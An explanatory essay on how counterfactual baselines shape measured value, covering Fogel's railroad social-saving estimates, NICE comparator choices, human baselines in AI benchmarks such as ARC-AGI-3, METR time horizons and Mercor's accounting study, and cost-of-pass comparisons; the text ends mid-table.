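In a 1964 book, Fogel added the journey from the farm to the nearest large market. Many farms lay so far from water that hauling a crop there by wagon would have cost more than the crop was worth. Nobody would have paid for such a trip, so its cost can't measure what the railroad was worth. Fogel therefore assumed that farmers would have abandoned land more than 40 miles from a waterway, and he counted the land's lost rent instead of the cost of hauling its crops. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013) break down his estimate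 for agriculture in a working paper that shares the book's title, *Railroads and American Economic Growth*.

| Source of the loss without railroads, 1890 | Million dollars | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Costlier shipping from the Midwest to the East and South | 73 | 0.6% |
| Costlier trips to market for farms within 40 miles of a waterway | 94 | 0.8% |
| Lost rent from land farther away | 154 | 1.3% |
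| Total | 321 | 2.7% |

Fogel also calculated a version in which every shipment still took place, however much it cost to send by wagon. Even then, with non-agricultural freight included but passengers left out, the total was at most 4.7% of GNP. He concluded that railroads had been useful but not indispensable.

### Canals that nobody built

A country without railroads would probably have dug more canals. Fogel identified 37 that would have been worth building, about 5,000 miles in total, and worked out their routes and gradients from detailed maps. According to Donaldson and Hornbeck, he estimated that these canals would have removed 30% of the loss on trips between farms and markets. That alone lowers the estimated loss for agriculture from 2.7% of GNP to about 2.1%. *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy* (Fogel, 1979) gives a figure of 1.8%, probably because Fogel also assumed that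 some roads would have been better. He added that if the canals had cost twice his estimate to dig, the figure would have risen only to 1.9%.

The economic historian Paul David pointed out that Fogel's numbers imply a return of more than 50% a year on these canals. Actual canals earned a net 1.3% of their construction cost in 1889, but that figure covers only what their owners received, after decades of competition from railroads. A high return makes it more believable that somebody would have built the canals, but it is also a reason to check whether they could have done as much as Fogel claimed. Donaldson and Hornbeck later found that they could not.

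### Why the estimates differ

Critics disagreed about whether the social saving was too high or too low. Boyd and Walton argued in 1972 that it was too high, because the formula multiplies the price difference by the quantity people ship when transport is cheap. People would have shipped less at the higher price, so they would not have paid the whole of that extra cost. If a 1% rise in price reduces the quantity by 1%, the benefit to users as a share of the social saving is

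ln(*r*) ÷ (*r* − 1)

where *r* is the old price divided by the new one. The formula is almost right for a small improvement and badly wrong for a large one. Leunig's figures show that the true benefit is 95% of the social saving when the price falls by a tenth, 69% when it halves and 26% when it falls to a tenth of its old level. (Statisticians who compile price indices have the same problem with quantities that change, and some handle it by chaining their indices from year to year.) Fogel accepted the criticism in 1979 and calculated that it would reduce his agricultural figure by 28%. This supported his conclusion, since he had wanted an upper limit.

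David (1969), in *Transport innovation and economic growth*, disputed that the social saving is an upper limit on the benefit. Cheap transport lets a factory sell to a larger area, and a larger factory may be able to produce each item at a lower cost. The social saving leaves out this gain because it counts only savings on transport. David's argument is right in principle, but his suggestion that the full benefit could be ten times as large is a guess. Leunig notes that David named no industries in which this had happened. He suggests the retailer Sears as a possible example, because it needed fast, reliable delivery across the country and its 1897 mail-order catalogue ran to 786 pages.

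Donaldson and Hornbeck kept Fogel's focus on agriculture but changed what they measured. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and used the results to estimate each county's "market access", which is higher when a county can trade cheaply with many people. Between 1870 and 1890, a 1% increase in market access was associated with an increase of about 1.1% in the value of a county's farmland. They then recalculated market access without any railroads and estimated that farmland would have lost 63.5% of its value in 1890, an annual loss equal to 3.40% of GNP. The final article, published in 2016, lowered these figures to 60% and 3.2%.

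The 63.5% loss looks far larger than Fogel's 2.7% mostly because it is a share of farmland value, while Fogel's figure is a share of GNP. All the farmland in the country earned only 5.35% of GNP, so by this measure losing all of it could not have cost more than that. As shares of GNP, the two estimates are close. The two studies differ more on canals. Donaldson and Hornbeck find that Fogel's extra canals would have avoided only 13% of the loss, because railroads had reached far more places than a few long canals could. Even so, the canals' benefits would have exceeded their annual capital costs.

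Land values miss any gain that doesn't end up as rent. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) used county census data to look for such gains in manufacturing. On average, manufacturers spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of revenue. In a perfectly efficient market they would be equal, since firms would keep expanding until an extra dollar of inputs brought in only a dollar. The gap suggests that something, such as a lack of credit or weak competition, was keeping firms too small. When railroads helped them grow, the extra output was therefore worth more than the extra inputs. The social saving is an upper limit only if there is no such gap.

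With the 1890 population held fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that national productivity, by which they mean the value of output minus the cost of inputs, would have been 5.5% lower without railroads. They add Fogel's 2.7% for freight, which makes the total about three times his estimate. They also estimate the loss if fewer immigrants had come to a poorer country. The population then shrinks until workers are as well off as they were with railroads, and the loss grows to 27%.

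| Estimate | Alternative to railroads | Outcome measured | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogel, 1962 | Wagons only | Cost of shipping food between regions | More than 33% |
| Fogel, 1962 | Boats and wagons | Cost of shipping food between regions | About 1% |
| Fogel's 1964 book | Existing waterways and wagons | All farm freight, plus rent of abandoned land | 2.7% |
| Fogel's 1964 book | The same, plus 5,000 miles of canals | All farm freight, plus rent of abandoned land | 2.1% |
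| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Existing waterways and wagons | Value of farmland | 3.4% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | The same, plus 5,000 miles of canals | Value of farmland | 3.0% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Existing waterways and wagons, same population | National productivity, excluding freight savings | 5.5% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg | Existing waterways and wagons, smaller population | National productivity, excluding freight savings | 27% |

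The choice of counterfactual alone explains the drop from a third of GNP to 1%, the effect of the canals, and the jump from 5.5% to 27%. Most of the rise from Fogel's 2.7% to Hornbeck and Rotemberg's 8.2% comes from a change in the outcome measured, because Hornbeck and Rotemberg add manufacturing. The step from 2.7% to 3.4% also reflects a change in method, since Fogel assumed a 40-mile limit, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated the effect on farmland from data.

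The 27% figure is how much smaller the American economy would have been without railroads, assuming the remaining workers would have been no worse off. It therefore does not measure the harm that the average American would have suffered. The 5.5% figure is the better guide to what railroads did for a given number of people, and it depends on how accurately the census figures measure the gap between revenue and cost.

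### Incremental cost-effectiveness in health care

Health economists compare a new treatment with an existing one by dividing the extra cost by the extra health. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER):

ICER = (cost of new − cost of old) ÷ (health from new − health from old)

They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Suppose patients with some illness can have treatment A, B or C, and C is the newest.

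| Option | Cost per patient | QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | £0 | 2.0 |
| A | £5,000 | 2.5 |
| B | £12,000 | 3.0 |
| C | £22,000 | 3.1 |

A health service that will pay up to £30,000 for a QALY could accept or reject C, depending on what it compares C with.

| C compared with | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | ICER | Highest cost at which C meets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | £22,000 | 1.1 | £20,000 | £33,000 |
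| A | £17,000 | 0.6 | £28,333 | £23,000 |
| B | £10,000 | 0.1 | £100,000 | £15,000 |

C looks like good value against no treatment and poor value against B. If B is available, C's £20,000 figure includes a full QALY that patients could have had from B for £12,000. The correct procedure is to rank the options by cost and compare each with the next-best remaining one. Analysts first remove any option that costs more and does less than another. They also remove an option if moving from it to the next one costs less per QALY than reaching it did. If B cost £9,000, for example, going from nothing to A would cost £10,000 per QALY, but going from A to B would cost £8,000 per QALY. A service willing to pay for A should then always choose B, so analysts remove A.

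The makers of C, like the owner of Ricardo's best field, can charge a premium only for what C adds to the next-best alternative. Before B existed, they could have charged up to £23,000 for C. B's arrival lowers that limit to £15,000. If B's patent expires and its cost falls to £4,000, the limit falls to £7,000, even though C works as well as before.

The £30,000 limit represents a second alternative, the care that other patients lose when the service spends money here. Choosing C over B costs an extra £10,000 and gains 0.1 QALY. If the service could have bought a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, the same money would have gained about 0.33 QALYs. The patient who gets C is slightly better off, but patients as a whole lose about 0.23 QALYs.

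### How NICE chooses a comparator

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should fund. At the start of an appraisal it publishes a scope, which names the patients, the outcomes and the comparators. The main test for a comparator is established practice in the NHS, so even the best treatment doesn't qualify if NHS patients can't get it. Established practice can mean several treatments, no active treatment, or a drug that doctors routinely prescribe for a purpose outside its licence.

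Established practice can be a poor baseline if it wastes money. If the NHS were paying £40,000 for a treatment no better than B, C would appear to save £18,000 per patient. NICE's committees can exclude such a comparator. They consider whether earlier NICE guidance recommends it and whether its use is so entrenched that it would continue until something replaced it. The second consideration requires predicting what doctors would do. If they would keep using the overpriced treatment, C would save money, even though switching to B would save more.

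Standard care can also change during an appraisal. Suppose NICE is still reviewing drug B when it starts on drug C. The scope for C can list B as a comparator, subject to NICE recommending it. If NICE does, the makers of C may have to supply a new comparison with B, often by combining separate trials, because nobody has tested the two drugs against each other. If the recommendation is very recent, though, the committee may decide that B is not yet established, since it considers what NHS doctors actually use. NICE also doesn't use treatments as comparators if the NHS is funding them only temporarily while more evidence is collected.

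Once NICE has published its guidance, the baseline is effectively fixed until somebody reviews the decision. NICE doesn't reopen every old recommendation when a better treatment appears, so it could have approved C at £28,333 per QALY a year before B arrived, then rejected an identical drug a year later. Both decisions would have used the right comparator for their date. A ratio from an old appraisal records what the treatment was once worth, but a health service should recalculate it before using it in a new decision.

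### Comparison with replacement level

Ricardo's worst field is like the replacement player in baseball. Both are the zero point against which better ones are measured, both are available for almost nothing, and both get worse as more are needed. Adding major-league teams therefore raises the value of every good player, other things being equal, just as bringing the third field into use raised the rent of the first.

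Removing one baseball player and removing all the railroads differ in how everyone else responds. WAR is calculated as if a substitute took the missing player's place and everyone else carried on as before. That is reasonable for one player, because his injury doesn't change how many substitutes exist or what they cost. It would fail if every regular in the league were hurt at once, since teams would run through the decent substitutes and start bidding up their pay. Without any railroads, farmers would abandon land, engineers would dig canals, and immigrants would go elsewhere, and these responses can matter more than the original cost difference. Fogel's basic formula leaves them out, much as WAR does, and he defended it only as an upper limit. Scale also matters when a company compares an AI system with the wage of the worker it might replace, because wages may change if every company does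 the same.

Economists also let the price of the alternative vary. Baseball analysts assume that a substitute costs about the minimum salary and compare only performance, while an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) compares both cost and performance. A drug's ICER therefore improves when its maker lowers the price, whereas a player's wins above replacement (WAR) doesn't change when he takes a pay cut.

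## Human baselines: which people, under what conditions

Evaluators can seldom look up a human baseline for an AI system, so they have to recruit people, give them the test and score the answers. Their choices in doing this can change the human score considerably, and a reader who sees only "human performance: 62%" can't tell what those choices were.

*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which studies what test scores mean and how far to trust them. It sets out a framework for judging human baselines and applies it to 113 baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. It concludes that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure the difference between people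 and models reliably, even though researchers often use them to claim "super-human" performance. *Position* (2025), the version published that July, covers 115 baselines and turns the framework into a checklist for designing, running and reporting a baseline study. When a baseline is poorly documented, readers can't tell whether the human score is too low, which can happen if nobody tried hard, or too high, which can happen if the evaluators dropped everyone who struggled.

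### Building the baseline

Evaluators first decide what kind of people the baseline should represent. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick and common-sense questions, compares models with people who have no specialist knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, compares them with members of the general public. A test of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon usually calls for experts, but *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that "expert" can include people whose expertise has little to do with the threat.

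Which members of that population take part depends on how they are recruited. The ARC Prize Foundation tested ARC-AGI-3 on 486 people who could come to a centre in San Francisco on a Monday, Wednesday or Friday. They had varied occupations, but they weren't a random sample of humanity.

Pay affects how hard people try and which tasks they attempt. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants completed about nine games per session on average, so the $5 bonus for each game solved was worth at most about $45 to a typical participant, on top of a fixed fee of about $130. Some people responded by abandoning difficult games and rushing through as many easy ones as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation excluded their sessions, which is reasonable if the baseline should represent people who are trying. But removing half-hearted attempts also tends to raise the human score, so evaluators should set the exclusion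 rule before they see the results.

The foundation prompted people to stop after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, so most people who failed probably gave up. Better pay might have changed the results more than a longer time limit would.

Evaluators must also decide which tools people may use. The same specialist provides a different baseline with only a pencil, with a search engine and laboratory software, or with an AI model. Most human baselines exclude AI because evaluators want to compare the system with people rather than with another system.

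People and models should get the same number of attempts, or the report should say that they didn't. People tested on ARC-AGI-3 got one attempt at each game, though they could restart the level they were on. If evaluators keep the best of a model's five answers but let each person answer only once, the model's score reflects its extra attempts as well as its ability.

The last choice is how to summarise the results, which can give the same people very different "human scores". Suppose ten people each have a 20% chance of solving any puzzle in a set, independently of one another. Their average score would be about 20%, but about 89% of the puzzles would be solved by at least one of them.

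| Summary | Calculation | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.2 | 20% |
| Puzzles that at least two people solve | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹ | 62% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solves | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ | 89% |

If ten people try every puzzle in a benchmark, each with an independent 20% chance of solving it, the designers can delete every puzzle that fewer than two of them solved and truthfully call the rest 100% solvable by humans. The original ten would average 28% on the remaining puzzles, while ten new people would average 20%, because the remaining puzzles are disproportionately ones on which the original ten were lucky.

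### The same score against different people

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. That ranking came from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the February exam in Illinois, which attracts many who failed in July and are trying again. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez compared the same score with the scores of other groups of test-takers.

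| GPT-4 compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th | not given |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

OpenAI's figure was accurate for the February group, but few readers would have guessed that many people in that group had already failed the exam. For a client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer, the last row is the relevant comparison, because people who fail the exam can't practise. In that comparison, GPT-4 was about average overall and poor at the part of the exam that most resembles legal work.

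On ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3, the human score depends on how the results are summarized. More than 400 people took part in the testing, and the average participant scored about 60%, but the leaderboard gives the human score as 100%, which reflects what participants solved collectively. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the average participant but fall well short of the group's combined result.

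A small sample adds noise to whichever figure the evaluators choose. SimpleBench's human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Its website used to claim that they outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. The team has since crossed the claim out, and it was never very secure, because a different nine people might easily have averaged less than the model. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, the 95% confidence interval for the average of nine people would extend about 8 points either side, more than four times the 1.8-point gap.

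### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM has two levels of compliance for most items. To meet the minimum, a report with a human baseline must include who took part, what resources and how much time they had, and how they scored. For full credit, the developer must also explain how it recruited and motivated the participants, how long they typically spent on a question, how uncertain the human score is, and how the human test differed from the model's. All of this must appear in the developer's own report, even if someone else collected the data. The standard also recommends choosing the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

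The choice of people and test conditions matters for safety because a careless baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Experts who are tired or badly paid may score below their ability, so a model can beat them without matching a rested, motivated expert.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, most good reasons for omitting a human baseline will probably be of two kinds. The comparison may be infeasible, for example because people would have to make prohibited substances, or uninformative, because weaker models already score far above the experts. The developer can then use another point of reference, such as a score that a panel of specialists agreed in advance would be worrying.

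*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others.

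One of those comparisons has a flaw, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory procedures, the experts had to pick out every correct answer in a list, while Gemini had to choose only one. Finding every correct answer is much harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on that version and 59% when it had to choose one answer, although the two sets of questions also differed slightly. Comparing the experts' score on the harder version with a model's score on the easier one therefore overrates the model, possibly by about 15 points.

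### Counting human actions in ARC-AGI-3

Ten people tried each ARC-AGI-3 game without instructions, and the human baseline comes from the number of actions they took. The foundation scores a system by squaring the ratio of the human count to the system's, up to a cap, so doubling the human count quadruples any score that stays below the cap. If a system needs 40 actions on a level, it scores 6% against a second-best person who needed 10 and 25% against a median person who needed 20. In official runs, the foundation also stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline.

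The human baseline changed in April 2026 from the second-best tester to the median one, but readers can miss this because the 20 April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* contains both definitions. The section on scoring still describes the second-best person, while the section on human results gives the official baseline as the "upper median", the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a later paper on how models play these games, uses the upper median.

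The new definition makes less difference on the hardest levels, where fewer people finish. Only people who finish a level have an action count for it, and a game can qualify for the benchmark with just two of its ten testers solving it. In that case, the baseline for the last level comes from those two people. The upper median of their action counts is the higher one, which is also the second-best, so the old and new rules give the same baseline. The rules also agree when three people finish. When six finish, which happened in many games, the upper median is the fourth-best count.

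Later levels also count for more, because beginners can sometimes pass the first level by luck. In a game with five levels, the last contributes a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. Players must complete every earlier level to reach the last one, so the human baseline for the level with the most weight is based on the fewest people. Those people were good enough to get that far, so "the median human" on a difficult last level may be the median of a small and talented group.

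### From human completion times to time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, measures difficulty by how long people take. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering and research. For each one, METR pays skilled people to do the work, with bonuses for speed or success, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours instead of the usual average of 5.) Models then attempt each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

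success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *H*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task and *b* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *H* the success rate is 50%, so a model with a horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take people two hours. It may finish them in minutes.

If every human time in the formula were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long. The growth rate would not change, because a constant factor cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. Errors in the human baseline therefore matter a great deal for estimating what a model can do today, but less for estimating how fast models are improving, provided the times are off by about the same factor for short and long tasks.

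METR estimates how long a task takes humans without counting people who gave up, ran out of time or submitted a wrong answer. If two people finish a task in 2 and 8 hours and two others fail, it counts as a 4-hour task (the geometric mean of the two successful times), even though half the participants didn't complete it. This makes tasks look shorter than they are for a typical participant. Participants' lack of background knowledge has the opposite effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the human times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because participants know much less about each task than a professional who does similar work in their job.

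In the 2025 paper that introduced the time horizon, METR's researchers found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to solve the same problems in it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in January 2026. If the same ratio applied to every task, its horizon in maintainers' time would be between 18 and 64 minutes. The ratio probably doesn't apply that widely, since it comes from a handful of problems in one code base, and many of METR's tasks are self-contained puzzles that nobody knows in advance. Still, the published horizon probably overstates the length of task a model could take over from a company's own engineers. A company considering an outside contractor has less reason to discount the figure.

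For most of its longest tasks, METR estimates how long people take instead of measuring it. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The share of these long tasks with measured human times fell from 43% (6 of 14) to 16% (5 of 31). Estimating is common elsewhere too. Professionals estimated that the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of office work, take one to two hours on average. Estimating saves paying a skilled person for a full day per attempt. But long tasks are the ones that separate the strongest models, so the estimates matter most for the models that people most want to know about.

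METR's confidence intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human times. METR calculated the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes, by resampling the tasks and the model's attempts while keeping the human times fixed. The true uncertainty is wider, but nobody can calculate how much wider without timing more people. The openWAR simulations in baseball have a similar limitation, because they resampled the plays but kept the definition of a replacement player fixed.

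A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary target, since people fail long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, proposes finding the task length at which a model succeeds as often as people do. The human baseline would then depend on how often people fail as well as on how long they take. METR gives little weight to its data on human failures because, it says, participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a thread about the same proposal, shows why that caution is sensible. With METR's human data as they stand, the thread puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 444 billion minutes, but the figure drops to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks. Such instability would be expected if the success rates of people and models fall at nearly the same pace,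 because two almost parallel curves may cross very far away or not at all. The thread's estimate of when models would match people moved much less, from early to late 2026.

### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

On 1 October 2026 the company Mercor published a comparison in which the model beat every human participant. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. Each worked without AI on four scenarios based on the month-end close, when accountants check and finalise a company's books. They had to search that company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

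| | Accountants | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 37% on average, from 0% to about 90% | 100% on all 20 attempts |
| Time per attempt | mostly 30 to 180 minutes | under 10 minutes |
| Cost per grading criterion met | $10.35 | $0.21 |

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the model's scores were perfect, so nobody could improve on them. The study instead compared the model with unassisted people.

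The difference in accuracy is far too large to be explained by the small sample of 12. When models overtook accountants is less clear, because it depends on which accountants are meant. OpenAI's o3 passed the human average of 37% in spring 2025. GPT-5, released that summer, scored about 69%, which was still below the best human attempts. Whether the accountants did better than expected also depends on whether five and a half years of experience counts as junior or mid-level. Barton calls them junior accountants. The task writers had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so 37% is better than expected for a junior group but much worse than expected for a mid-level one.

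The cost figures combine price with accuracy. Mercor priced the accountants' time at the median American accountant's wage and divided by the number of criteria they met, so each criterion they missed raised the cost per criterion met. If they met 37% of the criteria, the cost per criterion attempted was about $3.80, or 18 times the model's cost instead of 49. Both ratios favour the model by a wide margin, but only the smaller one compares the cost of attempting the work.

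The model's perfect score applies to simplified tasks, and the full benchmark, APEX-Accounting, is harder. When Mercor launched it with 160 tasks, the best model met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt, according to *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*. The leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* lists 100 tasks and a top score of 71.5%. Neither score is close to 100%, and the 15-point rise isn't a clean measure of progress because the two versions have different numbers of tasks.

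The study's conditions also differed from an accountant's normal work. Participants had no colleagues to ask and no previous experience with the company whose files they were reading. The scoring was strict, since one overlooked number could make several later answers wrong. If a result depends on ten details and a person gets each right 90% of the time, all ten will be right only 35% of the time. An average of 37% is therefore consistent with accountants getting most details right. Barton acknowledges these limits and says the results don't mean accountants are replaceable, because the tasks left out work such as talking to clients.

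Mercor has a commercial interest in how people read the study. It recruits professionals to help train AI models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year. It gains when AI developers treat its benchmarks as a fair measure of professional work, and when they conclude that they need harder tasks, which take more experts to write. Barton concludes in the article that harder tasks are needed. Mercor's interest is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the study with accountants working in their own firms, but not a reason to dismiss the scores, particularly as Barton discloses most of the facts that count against a sweeping interpretation.

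### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Mercor's tasks were difficult for people partly because the task writers were trying to make AI models fail. The writers kept adding realistic but easily missed requirements until the models of the day failed, and they did not have to check that an ordinary accountant could still do the work in an afternoon.

An example shows how much this kind of selection can distort a comparison. Suppose a person and a model each solve 60 of 100 tasks. The person solves 50 of the 60 tasks that the model solves and 10 of the 40 that it fails.

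| Tasks that the designers keep | Number of tasks | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Those the model failed | 40 | 25% | 0% |
| Those the model failed and the person solved | 10 | 100% | 0% |

Neither the person nor the model has changed, and they are equally good on the original tasks. Selecting against the model drives its score to zero, but it also cuts the person's score by more than half, because tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Suppose a new model solves all 40 tasks in the second row. It beats the person by 100% to 25%, and anyone who takes 25% as a measure of human skill will think people are much worse at the job than they are. The new model did solve tasks that the person couldn't, but the size of its lead is weak evidence of how they would compare on the original 100 tasks.

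Requiring that people can solve the tasks has the opposite effect. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI", which matches the last row of the table. This rule suits the foundation's goal of finding abilities that people have and models lack, but it guarantees a large human lead at launch. The best models scored below 1% in March 2026, which showed that tasks easy for people and hard for models existed, but not how common they are among all the things people do.

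The selection of examples can also distort comparisons between models. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* mentions a clinical benchmark whose designers picked examples that were hard for OpenAI's models. Other companies' models and the physicians who provided the human baseline have an advantage on that test, because they don't share all of those weaknesses.

Evaluators can limit the distortion from task selection by also testing people and models on a random sample of the original, unfiltered tasks. The difference between these scores and those on the selected tasks would show how much the selection matters. Without such a sample, a human baseline on selected tasks is still useful for tracking successive models on the same test, but it is a poor guide to how people compare with AI across a whole occupation.

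### Do human baselines drift?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes human performance as "a more static comparison point" than the latest results from AI models. That is surely right over a year or two, because people's unaided abilities change slowly. By contrast, the best model's score on the accounting tasks rose from near zero to 100% in little more than two years.

Even slow changes in human skill can add up, and evaluators have little evidence of how fast they happen. The bar exam is held twice a year, but researchers usually test people on an AI benchmark once and then use the result for years, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its superforecasters. To tell a change in skill from a change in who took part, evaluators would need to give similar people similar tasks several years apart.

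Practice is one possible cause of drift. ARC-AGI-3 measures how people cope with a game they have never seen, and the foundation has released 25 games publicly. The games it uses for official scores remain secret, but a future tester who has played the public ones will know how such games tend to work. If the foundation recruited a new group in 2028, those people might well need fewer actions than the first group did, and a model with an unchanged action count would then score lower.

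AI use is likely to matter more. An evaluator who asks people to work at home without AI can't easily tell whether they obeyed, and each person who cheats pulls the "human" score towards the score of whatever model they used. Testing people in a supervised room, as the foundation did, largely avoids this, but it doesn't remove any effect that past AI use has had on their skills. Accountants who have let software search their files for three years may have become worse at spotting an overlooked number, or better at it from checking the software's mistakes. Either change would shift an unassisted baseline, and a study of the accountants' scores in a single year couldn't reveal it.

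Evaluators sometimes change a human baseline by correcting it. When METR updated its test suite in January 2026, it revised the human time estimates for 26 tasks, although people had not become faster or slower at them.

The unassisted baseline may also stop describing a realistic alternative to the AI. In 2020, nearly every accountant a firm could hire worked without AI. A firm buying software in 2026 will often choose between the software alone and an accountant who already uses similar software, and Mercor's 37% doesn't measure that accountant's performance. To inform the firm's decision, evaluators would have to test accountants with their usual tools and repeat the test whenever those tools change.

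## The cheapest alternative that does the job

Someone who needs a contract summarised or a bug fixed usually wants the cheapest way of getting it done well enough. The matching baseline is the lowest cost, among all the alternatives available on a given date, of producing work of at least a stated quality:

B(*q*, *t*) = the smallest *c*(*a*) among alternatives *a* that are available at date *t* and reach quality *q*

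Here *c*(*a*) is the full cost of getting one acceptable piece of work from alternative *a*. This baseline compares the costs of alternatives that meet the same quality standard, unlike replacement level in baseball, which compares the performance of players available at the same price. People are always included among the alternatives, so the baseline exists as long as somebody can do the job.

Suppose a person does a task for $100 and a new AI model does it equally well for $20, saving $80. Once anyone can buy that model, a newer one that does the task for $15 saves only $5, though it would save $85 compared with the person. The $85 is the value of AI as a whole for this task, because buyers would lose that much if every AI system disappeared. An economist studying how AI affects wages needs that figure, while a buyer choosing between the two models needs the $5 that the newer one adds.

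The two savings, $80 and $5, add up to $85, but the split depends on the order of release. If the $15 model had come out first, it would have saved the whole $85 and the $20 model would have saved nothing more. The baseline also depends on availability. If the developer of the $20 model had kept it for its own staff, the baseline for everyone else would still have been $100.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, calculated both kinds of savings for ten models released up to early 2025. One of their tests was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Hiring a human expert would have cost more than $15 a problem. A buyer who could also use Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and chose the cheaper option for each problem, would have paid $8.67 on average. But once reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before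 answering, were also available, Llama and the other large general-purpose models together lowered the cost by only 0.1%. Without the reasoning models, the cost would have been about five times as high.

### Failed attempts and checking

A model that often fails can still be the cheapest alternative if each attempt costs little. Erol and colleagues divide the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds, which gives the expected cost of one correct answer, or "cost-of-pass". The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the buyer can recognise a correct answer at no cost. The second assumption is reasonable for a mathematics test with an answer key, but most office work has no answer key.

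The $20 and $15 models could have these prices and success rates:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per attempt | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 50% |
| Cost per success, if checking is free | $20 | $15 |
| Cost per success, if each check costs $10 | $60 | $35 |

If each check costs $10, the older model saves $40 compared with the person, instead of $80. But the newer model saves $25 compared with the older one, instead of $5, because it needs half as many checks. Comparing models on price alone therefore understates the value of reliability.

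The quality bar can matter even more. If the buyer raises it so far that the older model always fails and the newer one passes a quarter of the time, the newer model costs $30 per success with free checking. The next-best alternative is then a person, who costs $100, so the newer model saves $70.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the time and cost of checking and redoing real office work. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the tasks for this OpenAI benchmark, basing them on work they had done. Other professionals then compared each model's work with the human version without knowing which was which. On the 220 public tasks, doing the task took a person 404 minutes and cost $361 on average, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes and cost $86.

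If a professional tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the work when it falls short, the expected cost is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

where *M* is the model's price, *R* the cost of review, *H* the human cost and *w* the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the human's. For GPT-5 this is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. Patwardhan and colleagues report the savings as ratios, so 2 would mean half the human cost and anything below 1 means that using the model costs more than doing without it.

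| Model | Tasks won | Human cost ÷ model price | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
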